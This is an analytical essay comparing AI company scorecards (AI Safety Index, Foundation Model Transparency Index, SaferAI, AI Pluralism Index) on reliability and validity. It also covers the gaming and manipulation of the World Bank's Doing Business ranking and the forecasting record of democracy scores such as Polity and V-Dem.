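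One of the ten indicators for information sharing records whether a company filled in the institute's survey. The survey asks about matters that companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their financial ties to outside evaluators. The institute prints the replies, so a company that answers becomes more transparent, but the indicator also grades companies partly on their cooperation with the institute.

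We can estimate what this is worth. If reviewers gave the ten indicators equal weight, raising one of them from an F to an A would add

$$\frac{4.0}{10 \times 6} \approx 0.07$$

to the overall score, more than twice what OpenAI lost.

In both editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI answered only for the Winter edition and fell from fourth to seventh in the Summer one, while Meta answered only for the Summer edition and rose from sixth to fourth. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and the replies also give reviewers evidence of good practices they would not otherwise see. But the gap between fifth and sixth place was 0.02 in one edition and 0.01 in the other, so the credit for taking part could have decided who came fifth.

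Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. This indicator mostly measures agreement with a policy, because a company can run excellent tests and still oppose a ban. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's country tiers have the same validity problem. Someone who thinks superintelligence could be catastrophic may still see a company's refusal as highly relevant to its safety. If every company refuses to endorse the statement, the indicator lowers all the grades without affecting the ranking.

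### Two scorers and a right of reply

The Foundation Model Transparency Index replaces broad grades with 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used for a model's final training run. Each "yes" is worth a point. Wan and colleagues argue that precise questions are needed because people use the word "transparency" loosely.

Two members of the team separately scored all 1,300 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 89.4% and discussed the other 138 until they settled on an answer. Agreement was about 85% in the 2023 and 2024 editions. Before the 2025 edition, the team made vague questions stricter and wrote an example of a good answer for each, which probably raised agreement.

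We can estimate how much of this agreement is due to chance. The final scores averaged 40.69, but replies from companies had raised them by 9.71 points, so the scorers' first answers were "yes" about 31% of the time. That gives

$$p_e = 0.31^2 + 0.69^2 \approx 0.57, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.894 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx 0.75,$$

which is good for judgements about corporate documents.

Both scorers worked from the same file on each company, however, so their agreement isn't evidence that the file was complete. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. For the other six, the team and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 both searched public sources, and the team combined the findings. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the team on 13 of a company's 100 questions, and less on 8. Not every extra document would have changed an answer, but this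 is one of the few measurements of what researchers overlook. Country indices that rely on one researcher per country probably miss information too, but nobody has measured how much.

The team then sent each company its scores and invited corrections. Companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 questions on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues want this dialogue because one of their aims is to get companies to disclose more. It also corrects mistakes, but mainly those that lowered a company's score, since a company has little reason to complain about a point it shouldn't have received.

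A company's score depends partly on how much work it puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. To see whether the first group was just more open, the team looked at six questions that anyone could answer from public material, such as whether a model's weights are available. The first group was more open, averaging 4.6 out of 6 compared with 3.5 for the second, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores. A good part of the gap in total scores therefore probably comes from who wrote the report.

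### Why the average went from 37 to 58 to 41

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency improved and then deteriorated. The rise and the fall are both partly real, but much of each comes from changes in the method and in the list of companies.

In 2023 the team looked for public information itself. In 2024 it kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to submit reports. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions per company. If each of these questions earned a point, they would explain most of the 21-point rise. For three companies, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures made up about half of their points.

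The gain in transparency was real, because the information became public. It included valuable figures for computing power that companies had never released, along with details that were easy to provide, such as several companies' statements that they had used no human labour to create training data. But companies disclosed this information because someone sent them a list of questions, so the rise is weak evidence that they were becoming more open of their own accord.

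The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because three things changed at once. The first was the list of companies. The team scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and only nine were in both editions. Four of the 13 were new, and none of them wrote its own report. For eight of the nine companies in both editions, the published figures allow a direct comparison:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
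| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average | 53 | 47 |

The ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly. So among the same companies the average dropped by about 6 points, while the published average dropped by 17. Roughly two thirds of the decline came from scoring different companies. (One passage of the 2025 edition gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table reproduce the published average.)

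Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones, and only 9 are the same. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it trained the model for, so a company that published the same general description in both years would have lost the point. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest data sources, and they can earn a point by saying that a supplier holds the information. Nobody has rescored the 2024 companies with the new questions, so we don't know whether the new list is harder overall.

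All nine companies submitted reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Anthropic still discussed its scores with the team at length and lost only 5 points.

The cleanest comparison of the two editions uses only the 9 unchanged questions and the 9 companies scored in both, which gives 81 pairs of answers. Wan and colleagues found clear cases among these of companies disclosing less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Mistral's 2024 model had openly available weights, but the model scored in 2025 did not, so Mistral changed its business strategy as well as its disclosure. These examples support the claim that some companies became more secretive, but not a decline of 17 points.

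### A reason for every score

SaferAI's ratings cover 12 safety frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Its researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment.

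Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the criteria deliberately describe an ideal that no AI company has reached. According to SaferAI, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Readers can check these ratings, which is their best feature. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for each of the 780 judgements, with the relevant quotations from the frameworks, in more than 100,000 words. A company that thinks it deserved 50% on a criterion can point to the sentence it believes SaferAI misread. Freedom House publishes similar explanations of its country ratings, but in much less detail.

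Published reasons for a score don't show how often another coder would have reached it. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. SaferAI reports no agreement figure from before that review. It acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%). If all the criteria had equal weight, moving one of them across that line would change the total by $25/65 \approx 0.4$ points. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind, so three such changes could reverse their order.

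SaferAI's other stated limits concern validity. It scores what a company writes, so a company with strong practices but a brief framework will do badly, and one that breaks its promises can do well. It also scores whether a commitment exists, but can't judge whether a company's danger thresholds are sensible. Its researchers excluded research papers and descriptions of individual models, which they had counted in their first ratings in 2024. They reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, and that counting everything would favour large companies that publish a lot. This makes the ratings more consistent across companies, but a company's score could differ between the two rounds even if its behaviour didn't change. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

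### When most of the answers are unknown

The AI Pluralism Index has the strictest requirement for public evidence. Coders give credit only for documents that anyone can inspect, such as the minutes of an advisory body or an audit that names its auditor, and they ignore press releases. These rules are meant to limit coders' discretion. If coders find no evidence on an indicator, they record it as "unknown", and the index reports the share of indicators they could code.

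That share is small. It ranges from about 15% to 40% of the indicators, with a median near 18%. The published ranking uses only the indicators with evidence, which puts OpenAI first with 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Anthropic second with 0.20. But the coders had evidence on about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If we count every unknown as a zero and then as a perfect score, and assume that the gaps are spread evenly, the possible ranges are approximately

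$$\text{OpenAI: } 0.13 \text{ to } 0.73, \qquad \text{Anthropic: } 0.06 \text{ to } 0.78.$$

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot can't really show which company is more open to outside influence. *Measuring What Matters* recommends publishing such ranges and using the lower figure for purchasing decisions, which would put the burden of proof on the company.

The paper promises to double-code a sample for each release but reports no agreement figure for the pilot, so readers can't yet compare the index's reliability with the 89.4% agreement of the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

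### Do the scorecards agree?

Five large American developers appear on at least three of the four scorecards.

| Company | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Transparency Index 2025 | SaferAI | AI Pluralism Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 46 | 34% | 0.20 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 35 | 33% | 0.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 41 | 20% | 0.15–0.17 |
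| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 31 | 21% | About 0.14 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 14 | 16% | Not listed |

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last on three scorecards, if we use the newer edition of the AI Safety Index. The order in between varies. Google is ahead of OpenAI on transparency but well behind it on the quality of its framework. Meta and Google DeepMind are nearly level in SaferAI's ratings, but the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI attributes this difference to the AI Safety Index's scope, which also covers safety research and model documentation.

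Scope can't explain everything, because the AI Safety Index has a domain for safety frameworks alone. The Future of Life Institute took that domain's four headings from SaferAI, and the Summer edition also drew on SaferAI's evidence, but the Institute's own reviewers did the grading. Comparing the two sets of grades is therefore an unplanned test of whether different coders judge the same documents alike. The Winter 2025 grades are the better comparison because SaferAI scored versions of the frameworks from about that time.

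| Company | SaferAI's score | AI Safety Index grade for safety frameworks, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D+ |

The two sets of coders agree about four companies and disagree about Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives less credit for a promise that a company "may" do something than for one that it "will", and it found a lot of the weaker wording in Google DeepMind's framework. The institute's reviewers may have cared less about wording, or they may have been influenced by what they knew of the company's research. Their written comments might show which explanation is right. Five companies are too few to estimate how often such disagreements occur.

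The scorecards also cover different companies. IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the transparency index's history, but IBM doesn't appear on the AI Safety Index, which concentrates on developers of the most capable models. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose more, probably because their customers ask for it. Including these companies would make a ranking of "the most responsible AI companies" look quite different.

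Where the scorecards do agree, their agreement is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because they all rely mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's staff concede that they find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice, and that they have to assume official reports are truthful. A company that protected the public well but published almost nothing would score badly on all the scorecards.

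## What rated governments and companies do to raise their scores

When the Foundation Model Transparency Index team sent AI companies a list of questions in 2024, the companies published facts they had never released before. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue that ratings work this way because those rated respond to them. Critics reply that those rated learn to raise their scores whether or not their conduct improves. The fullest evidence for both views comes from outside AI, from the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Governments rewrote laws to climb it, and the Bank closed it in 2021 after investigations found that its own staff had altered the data.

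### Why a ranking can change policy

In the introduction to a journal issue on such ratings, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue that a rating can influence governments without any threat of sanctions. The publisher decides what counts as a problem, and each new edition makes governments compare themselves with others again.

Doing Business scored the rules that small and medium-sized domestic firms faced when they registered, applied for building permits, paid taxes and so on. Most of the answers came from local lawyers, accountants and officials, who estimated what an imaginary firm would go through if it obeyed every rule. World Bank staff had expected competition, writing in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

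Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, collected 51 news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. In half of the countries, officials publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted the country to rise from 109th to 40th, and Russian presidential decrees set a target of 20th by 2018.

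By 2015 more than 50 countries had a reform committee that used the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries on average made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Doshi and colleagues don't know when each committee began, so some governments may have set one up because they were already reforming.

They also compared the years before and after 2006, when the Bank first ranked every country. After allowing for a steady trend, they found that once the Bank ranked every country, starting a business cost about 5% less and required about 2% fewer procedures than the previous year's figures would predict. Because most of each year's figure carries over to the next, effects of this size would build up to roughly 15% and 9%. But both results are only borderline significant, and the results for waiting time and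 minimum capital could easily be due to chance. Every country entered the full ranking at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison.

Their experiment is more convincing. They gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. Some also read that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw 130th rated their likelihood of recommending investment 1.1 points lower than those who saw 30th and 1.0 points lower than those who saw no rank, so a rank of 30th helped only slightly.

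Governments therefore have some reason to fear a bad rank. But the result also supports the critics. The economic facts were the same in all three groups, so a government that raised its rank with little real change would impress these investors as much as one that had made life easier for firms.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

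A small model shows how this can be true even if Kelley and Simmons are right. Suppose each extra point is worth $r$ to a government, which can gain $x$ points through real improvement at a cost of $ax^2/2$, and $y$ points through cosmetic changes at a cost of $by^2/2$. It will do more of each until the next point costs as much as it is worth, so

$$x = \frac{r}{a}, \qquad y = \frac{r}{b}.$$

If cosmetic changes cost a quarter as much ($b = a/4$), then $y = 4x$, and only a fifth of the rise in the score is real. Doubling the reward doubles both real and cosmetic changes, so a researcher would find more reforms but also a larger gap between the score and reality. In practice, the same few officials may have to do both, so cosmetic changes could also crowd out real ones.

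India shows how closely a government can follow an index. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a campaign in 2014 to improve the country's rank, and about a month later a government department published 46 proposals that matched the sub-indicators almost exactly. The government cut the time for registering a business from 27 days to one. After India climbed 30 places in a single year, an opposition leader said Modi should ask Indians whether business had become easier for them.

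Doshi and colleagues found that countries with reform committees gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 in other countries, so the committees apparently chose reforms that counted for more in the ranking. They compare this to teaching to the test but take no position on whether the reforms were good.

Alfaro, Auerbach and four other economists (2021), who reviewed the *Doing Business* index at the Bank's request, mention governments that changed minor technical matters to gain places, and others that resisted sound advice because following it would have hurt their scores. Most indicators assumed an imaginary firm in the country's largest business city, so a reform limited to that city could earn full credit. The Bank also surveyed real firms, and across countries the two measures of how long it takes to start a business had a correlation of nearly zero. The surveys asked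 slightly different questions, which explains part of the gap, but a shorter wait according to *Doing Business* was still poor evidence of a shorter wait for actual firms.

### How China stayed 78th

In 2017 Chinese officials complained repeatedly to the Bank's leaders that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital. By October the next edition was ready for the printer, and it ranked China 85th because other countries had improved faster.

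In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reconstructed what happened next. They were lawyers hired by the Bank, and they interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. By their account, aides to the Bank's president asked what would happen if Hong Kong's data counted towards China's score. China would have ranked 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea for political reasons. Staff next considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same rule would have raised other countries' scores too. Finally, the managers of the index looked for individual answers that they could defend changing. They altered three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th place.

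One of the three concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. A manager told the investigators that it was ideal because experts disagreed about the law's effect, and because the law was unique to China, so no other country's score would change. The staff used a real disagreement between coders to hide the change, which would have looked to an outsider like an ordinary judgement call.

Machen and colleagues blame pressure from the offices of the president and the chief executive, though they found no proof that the president, Jim Yong Kim, directly ordered improper changes. They do not accuse Chinese or other government officials of anything improper. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*).

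The draft of the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second. According to Machen and colleagues, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who had become a director at the Bank, told staff to find a way to move Jordan down. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov said two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East division had prompted this, but they denied asking for Jordan's removal. He also ordered staff not to count three of Azerbaijan's reforms, and defended this by saying he distrusted the Azerbaijani government.

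The World Bank corrected the rankings in December 2020. The table combines figures from Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and the Indian newspaper Udayavani.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

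Saudi Arabia's rank hardly changed, but it was no longer the most improved country. The Emirates' data had changed only because their tax system resembled Saudi Arabia's.

The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report* describes three layers of data review for the index, followed by meetings with managers and comments from the rest of the Bank. These checks could catch a careless coder but offered little protection against pressure from superiors. An internal audit found that managers had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data, according to NDTV, and employees told Machen and colleagues that they had feared for their jobs.

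Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, and the Bank paused the next edition. The World Bank (2021) announced on 16 September 2021 that it would discontinue the index. Four days later it released the review by Alfaro and colleagues, who had recommended a major overhaul instead.

They had wanted the Bank to ask more real firms about their experience, to measure useful public services as well as regulatory burdens, and to drop the overall ranking. The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), largely follows this advice. It scores regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice, partly from surveys of firms, and does not rank countries overall. Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank's Doing Business Index* (2022) gave 2023 as the expected release date, but the first edition came out in October 2024. It covered 50 economies, compared with 190 for Doing Business.

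### AI ranks as policy targets

Some governments have set similar goals for AI. Saudi Arabia aimed in its 2020 data and AI strategy to be among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, and Vietnam aimed in its 2021 strategy to be among the top 50 in AI research and use by the same year. Officials need a ranking to check such a goal, and they can choose from several. India's government has assigned ministries to monitor the country's performance on about thirty global indices, including the Global Innovation Index.

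Some AI indicators would be easy to raise. A ministry could earn the AGILE Index's half marks for a draft AI law with a bill it never expected to pass. Governments supply their own answers for the OECD's AI maturity score. Both indicators leave room for cheating, but this doesn't show that any government has cheated.

Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, is more worried about governments that follow the indices sincerely. He traced the data behind seven indices that their publishers presented as relevant to AI. In the edition of the Government AI Readiness Index he studied, only three of the 42 indicators were specifically about AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars it had, and how many AI research papers it produced. The rest were mostly older measures of competitiveness, innovation and digital government. An index of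 cities' AI readiness had no AI-specific indicators.

Erkkilä's explanation is that new publishers have little money, so they reuse existing data. An index built this way encourages the same policies that competitiveness rankings have long encouraged, such as attracting talent, opening up data and supporting innovative firms. Ethics and regulation get less attention because few comparable data on them exist. In 2020 Oxford Insights tested a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries. The United States and Britain did poorly on it, although both were near the top of the main ranking. The following year, Oxford Insights left the responsible-use scores out of the main index.

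The city index used Doing Business directly. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* notes that Doing Business was also a component of the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index. Oxford Insights took some of its data from that index. A Doing Business score raised as a favour to one government could therefore have raised its AI scores too, without anyone at the AI indices knowing.

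Erkkilä shows what the indices contained, but not that governments changed their policies because of them. He notes that many national AI strategies emphasise ethics, which suggests that governments were not simply copying the indices' priorities. Since his study, the Global Index on Responsible AI, first published in 2024, has also given governments that want a high score a different incentive, because it rewards protections for rights.

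### Promises that carry a penalty

SaferAI marks down safety frameworks that say "may" where they could say "will", but firmer commitments can expose companies to legal penalties. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large AI developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. A promise to pause training if a model reaches a stated danger level therefore carries more legal risk than a promise to "consider appropriate measures", which is harder to break.

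The fine is probably a weak incentive. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of their revenue for the year. A lawyer would worry more about an official finding that the company broke its safety promises, which could damage its reputation and help plaintiffs in other lawsuits against it.

Softening one commitment would typically lower a company's SaferAI score by less than half a point. A company that weighed this loss against the benefit of vaguer wording would often choose the vaguer wording, and its score would fall even if its engineers worked just as they had before.

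SB 53 limits how far a company can go in rewording its safety framework to raise its score. The framework must cover a list of topics, including how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so critics can compare the old wording with the new. The law also forbids materially false statements about how well the company is following its framework.

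SaferAI has found that some commitments weakened, but companies may weaken a commitment because they now think a threshold was badly drawn or because competitors made no similar commitment. A fairer test of the penalty's effect would compare changes in wording at companies it covers with changes at smaller developers it doesn't. About a dozen frameworks have been published, so even that comparison could detect only a large effect.

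### Telling improvement from gaming

A higher score can come about in several ways, and only some of them are gaming.

| What the rated party does | What happens in reality | Is the score more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| A company starts letting outsiders test its models and publishes the results | Safety practice improves | Yes, if the score was keeping up |
| A ministry translates its existing AI rules into English | Nothing changes, but coders can now find the rules | Yes |
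| A government publishes an AI strategy that nobody will fund | Nothing changes | No |
| Officials lean on the publisher to raise a score | Nothing changes | No |

Disclosure is hard to judge because publishing a document can mark an improvement, correct the record or only improve appearances, depending on what the index claims to measure. For example, releasing a figure for computing power is real progress on a transparency index, but if the index measures safety, the figure helps outsiders without making any model safer.

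Evidence that the rated party didn't supply can sometimes show whether a higher score reflects real improvement. If a country's score for protecting people from AI harms rises because protection has improved, complaints should start to get answers and regulators should start to open cases. If the score keeps rising and neither happens, it probably reflects paperwork.

Pressure on a publisher can look like a legitimate correction. Chinese officials told the Bank that it had overlooked their reforms, and AI companies make similar complaints to the transparency index's team about their disclosures. Such complaints are useful when they come with evidence that anyone can check, but dangerous when the publisher needs something from the complainant, as the Bank needed China's support for its capital increase.

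### Defences and what they cost

Unannounced indicators would make it harder for governments to prepare for an assessment. They would also make it harder for honest governments to know what counts as good policy, and the people running an index can use them to target a particular country. In 2019 Djankov brought forward a change to one Doing Business indicator after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, and introduced it weeks before publication. He later admitted that he may have been wrong not to tell member countries first.

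A safer version would publish a pool of 60 questions and have an outside body draw 20 of them at random for each edition. The price is noise. A country that would pass half of the 60 would typically score about 9 points too high or too low on a 100-point scale:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20} \times \frac{60-20}{60-1}} \approx 0.09$$

Asking every country the same 20 questions would cancel some of this error in comparisons between countries, but a country's change from one edition to the next would mean little.

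Outside evidence, such as surveys of firms or tests that a company doesn't control, is much harder to fake than a law on paper. It is also expensive, which probably explains much of B-READY's slow start. An AI index would have to find people whom an algorithm has refused a loan or a job, and many of them won't know that an algorithm made the decision.

**Published rebuttals** let readers see who asked for a change, what evidence they gave and whether the score moved. They would have made the Bank's changes for China much harder to hide. But governments and companies with large staffs will write more rebuttals, and, as with the transparency index, they will mostly dispute scores that are too low. Publishers could balance this by inviting civil society groups to challenge high scores. Rebuttals also conflict with Machen and colleagues' suggestion to keep rankings inside the team until the report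 is final, because companies can only correct the transparency index if its team shows them their scores early. A publisher could share the evidence file for comment and withhold the scores and ranks.

Anonymous coders are harder to pressure. Alfaro and colleagues recommend hiding respondents' identities and publishing their individual answers, so that outsiders can recalculate every score. Hiding identities only protects coders if there are enough of them. For 14% of the combinations of country and indicator, Doing Business had one or two respondents, whom a determined official could probably identify. An index with one researcher per country gives its coders even less anonymity.

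Raters would have one less reason to please the governments and companies they rate if they did not also sell them advice. The World Bank sold advice to governments that wanted to improve on the indicators it was scoring, which a panel of economists called "an apparent conflict of interest", according to Bloomberg (2021). A rater that stops selling advice loses income, and for a small organisation that may be the money that pays for the index. When SaferAI rated a framework it had helped to write, it disclosed its involvement instead.

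**Dropping the overall ranking** directly targets the incentive to game scores. Alfaro and colleagues argue that ranking countries on a mixture of indicators with arbitrary weights invites interference. The Cato Institute's *Doing Business under Fire* calls their advice a grave mistake because the ranking drew governments' attention to reform. If Kelley and Simmons are right about how ratings work, a publisher that gives up its ranking also gives up much of its influence. Journalists can also quickly rebuild a ranking from published scores, so one may persist outside the publisher's control.

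## The forecasting record of democracy scores

A score that governments try to influence can still help forecasters if it predicts outcomes the forecasters care about. AI governance indices are too new for anyone to know whether they predict such outcomes, but researchers have used democracy scores for decades to forecast civil wars, coups and the loss of democratic freedoms.

### Eighteen correct warnings and 233 false alarms

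The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, looked for signs that a stable country would soon face a civil war, a genocide, or a sudden collapse of democracy or central government. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting model. The researchers identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 and had suitable data for 117. For each one, they picked three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, and compared all four countries as they had been two years before the instability began.

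"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" (Goldstone et al., 2010) uses four predictors, chosen from a large number of variables. Three are infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and severe state discrimination against a minority. The fourth and strongest is regime type, which combines two components of Polity's scores, how openly a country chooses its leader and how freely people compete for political influence. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with "factionalism", Polity's term for polarised, uncompromising competition between rival blocs. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy.

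The model correctly classified about 82% of both the unstable and the stable cases. Goldstone and colleagues then ran a test closer to real forecasting. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model using only data from earlier years, ranked all eligible countries by risk, and treated a place in the top fifth as a warning of instability.

| | Instability began two years later | Country stayed stable |
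|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

Recall, the share of events that the forecaster warned about, was 86% (18 of 21). Precision, the share of warnings that came true, was 7% (18 of 251). The model classified 81% of all cases correctly, but a forecaster who always predicted "stable" would have been right in 98% of cases and missed all 21 crises. When events are rare, overall accuracy depends mostly on the uneventful cases, so it can be higher for a forecast that never warns of a crisis than for one that warns of most of them.

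Issuing 251 warnings at random would have caught about four crises, and by this fairer comparison the model did very well. Some of its false alarms may also have been early warnings, because Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years.

In one analysis, 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth became unstable two years later. That share is high partly because the researchers had chosen three stable countries for each unstable one, so a quarter of the cases in the sample were onsets of instability. In the 1995–2004 test, onsets made up 1.7% of cases, and the riskiest tenth contained 14 onsets among roughly 125 cases, or about 11%.

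The test was also not fully independent of the model's design, because Goldstone and colleagues chose their four variables using data up to 2003, which covered 17 of the 21 crises they "forecast". The model put three of the other four in the top fifth. PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, a summary of a later re-examination, reports that the model has done much worse since 2004, and that the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline.

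### When the predictor already contains the outcome

The political scientist James Vreeland objected in 2008 that Polity's coders counted some political violence, such as the intimidation of voters, as evidence of factionalism. Countries heading for civil war often already have such violence, so their regime scores partly reflect the conflict that researchers want to predict, a problem called contamination. Removing the suspect categories weakened the apparent link between civil war and mixed regimes, which are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic.

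Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, though it should have shrunk if regime type had only been standing in for unrest. The test is reasonable, but a rough measure of unrest can remove only part of the contamination. Royce's regression had the same problem when it used Polity to control for true democracy.

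How much contamination matters depends on what the model is for. A forecaster in 1993 could legitimately use early signs of violence to predict a war in 1995, even if coders had recorded them as features of the regime. But Goldstone and colleagues also find their result hopeful for policy, because governments can reform institutions more easily than they can change terrain or population. If the regime score is partly a measure of violence, reforming institutions may do less good than the model implies.

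Their data also contain a more mechanical overlap, because a country could be coded as having an "adverse regime change" if it fell six or more points on Polity's 21-point scale within three years. A country near the bottom of the scale can't fall that far, so full autocracies were partly immune by definition, though a revolution or state collapse could still count. The odds of an adverse regime change were 157 times as high in factional partial democracies as in full autocracies, while the odds of civil war were about 29 times as high. The scale probably explains some of that difference.

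### V-Dem's forecasts of democratic decline

V-Dem has used its scores to forecast changes in its own classification of countries as closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies or liberal democracies. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced two-year forecasts for 169 countries of "adverse regime transitions", in which a country drops to a lower class from one year to the next. Roughly 4% of countries make such a drop in a typical two-year period. The forecasts combine three machine-learning methods and use more than 400 variables, including V-Dem's scores and data on coups, armed conflict and national income.

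V-Dem's *V-Forecast* reports that the model scored 0.45 on the area under the precision-recall curve in test forecasts for 2010 to 2019. This measure averages precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, as forecasters lower the threshold for a warning until they have caught every transition. A forecast that gave every country the same risk would score about 0.04. That baseline may be slightly too low, because the yearly rate of transitions has ranged from 1.4% to 10%, but 0.45 would still be far above a corrected one.

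Giving every country the same risk is a very weak baseline, though. A better one would use only each country's current score and how close it is to the next class down. A closed autocracy can't drop any further, and a country just above a dividing line can drop after a tiny change. Suppose that a country's true level is exactly on a line and that random error puts its score above or below the line each year. If it is above this year, the chance that it drops within two years is

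$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4},$$

although nothing in the country has changed. The real figure must be much lower, since V-Dem's errors tend to persist from one year to the next. But a model could still earn credit for predicting noise, and ignoring drops that lie within V-Dem's uncertainty intervals would remove much of that credit.

V-Dem's published accuracy figures stop at 2019. V-Dem could now check its forecasts of transitions for 2022 and 2023, and a good result would be more convincing than the simulated ones. It may not do so soon, because the project's code page, *Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, describes the code as not under active development.

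Other forecasts also use V-Dem's ratings as the outcome. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025 2026 Technical Report* (2025) forecasts electoral violence as V-Dem's coders rate it. If coders became more pessimistic, a forecaster could correctly predict a decline that happened only in the ratings.

### Ratings that nobody had entered yet

To simulate past forecasts, V-Dem's researchers trained the model on data up to a given year, forecast the next two years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. But they appear to have used version 12 of V-Dem's data, from 2022, throughout. The original coders' ratings for 2010 did not exist until about 2012, so a forecaster in 2010 could not have used them.

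Coders' hindsight can leak into the forecast. If a coder gave Mali's 2010 institutions lower scores because of the March 2012 coup, a model using those scores would predict the coup partly from the coder's memory of it. Weidmann found such effects to be small, but a machine-learning model that searches 400 variables for early signs of decline is well suited to picking up even a small one.

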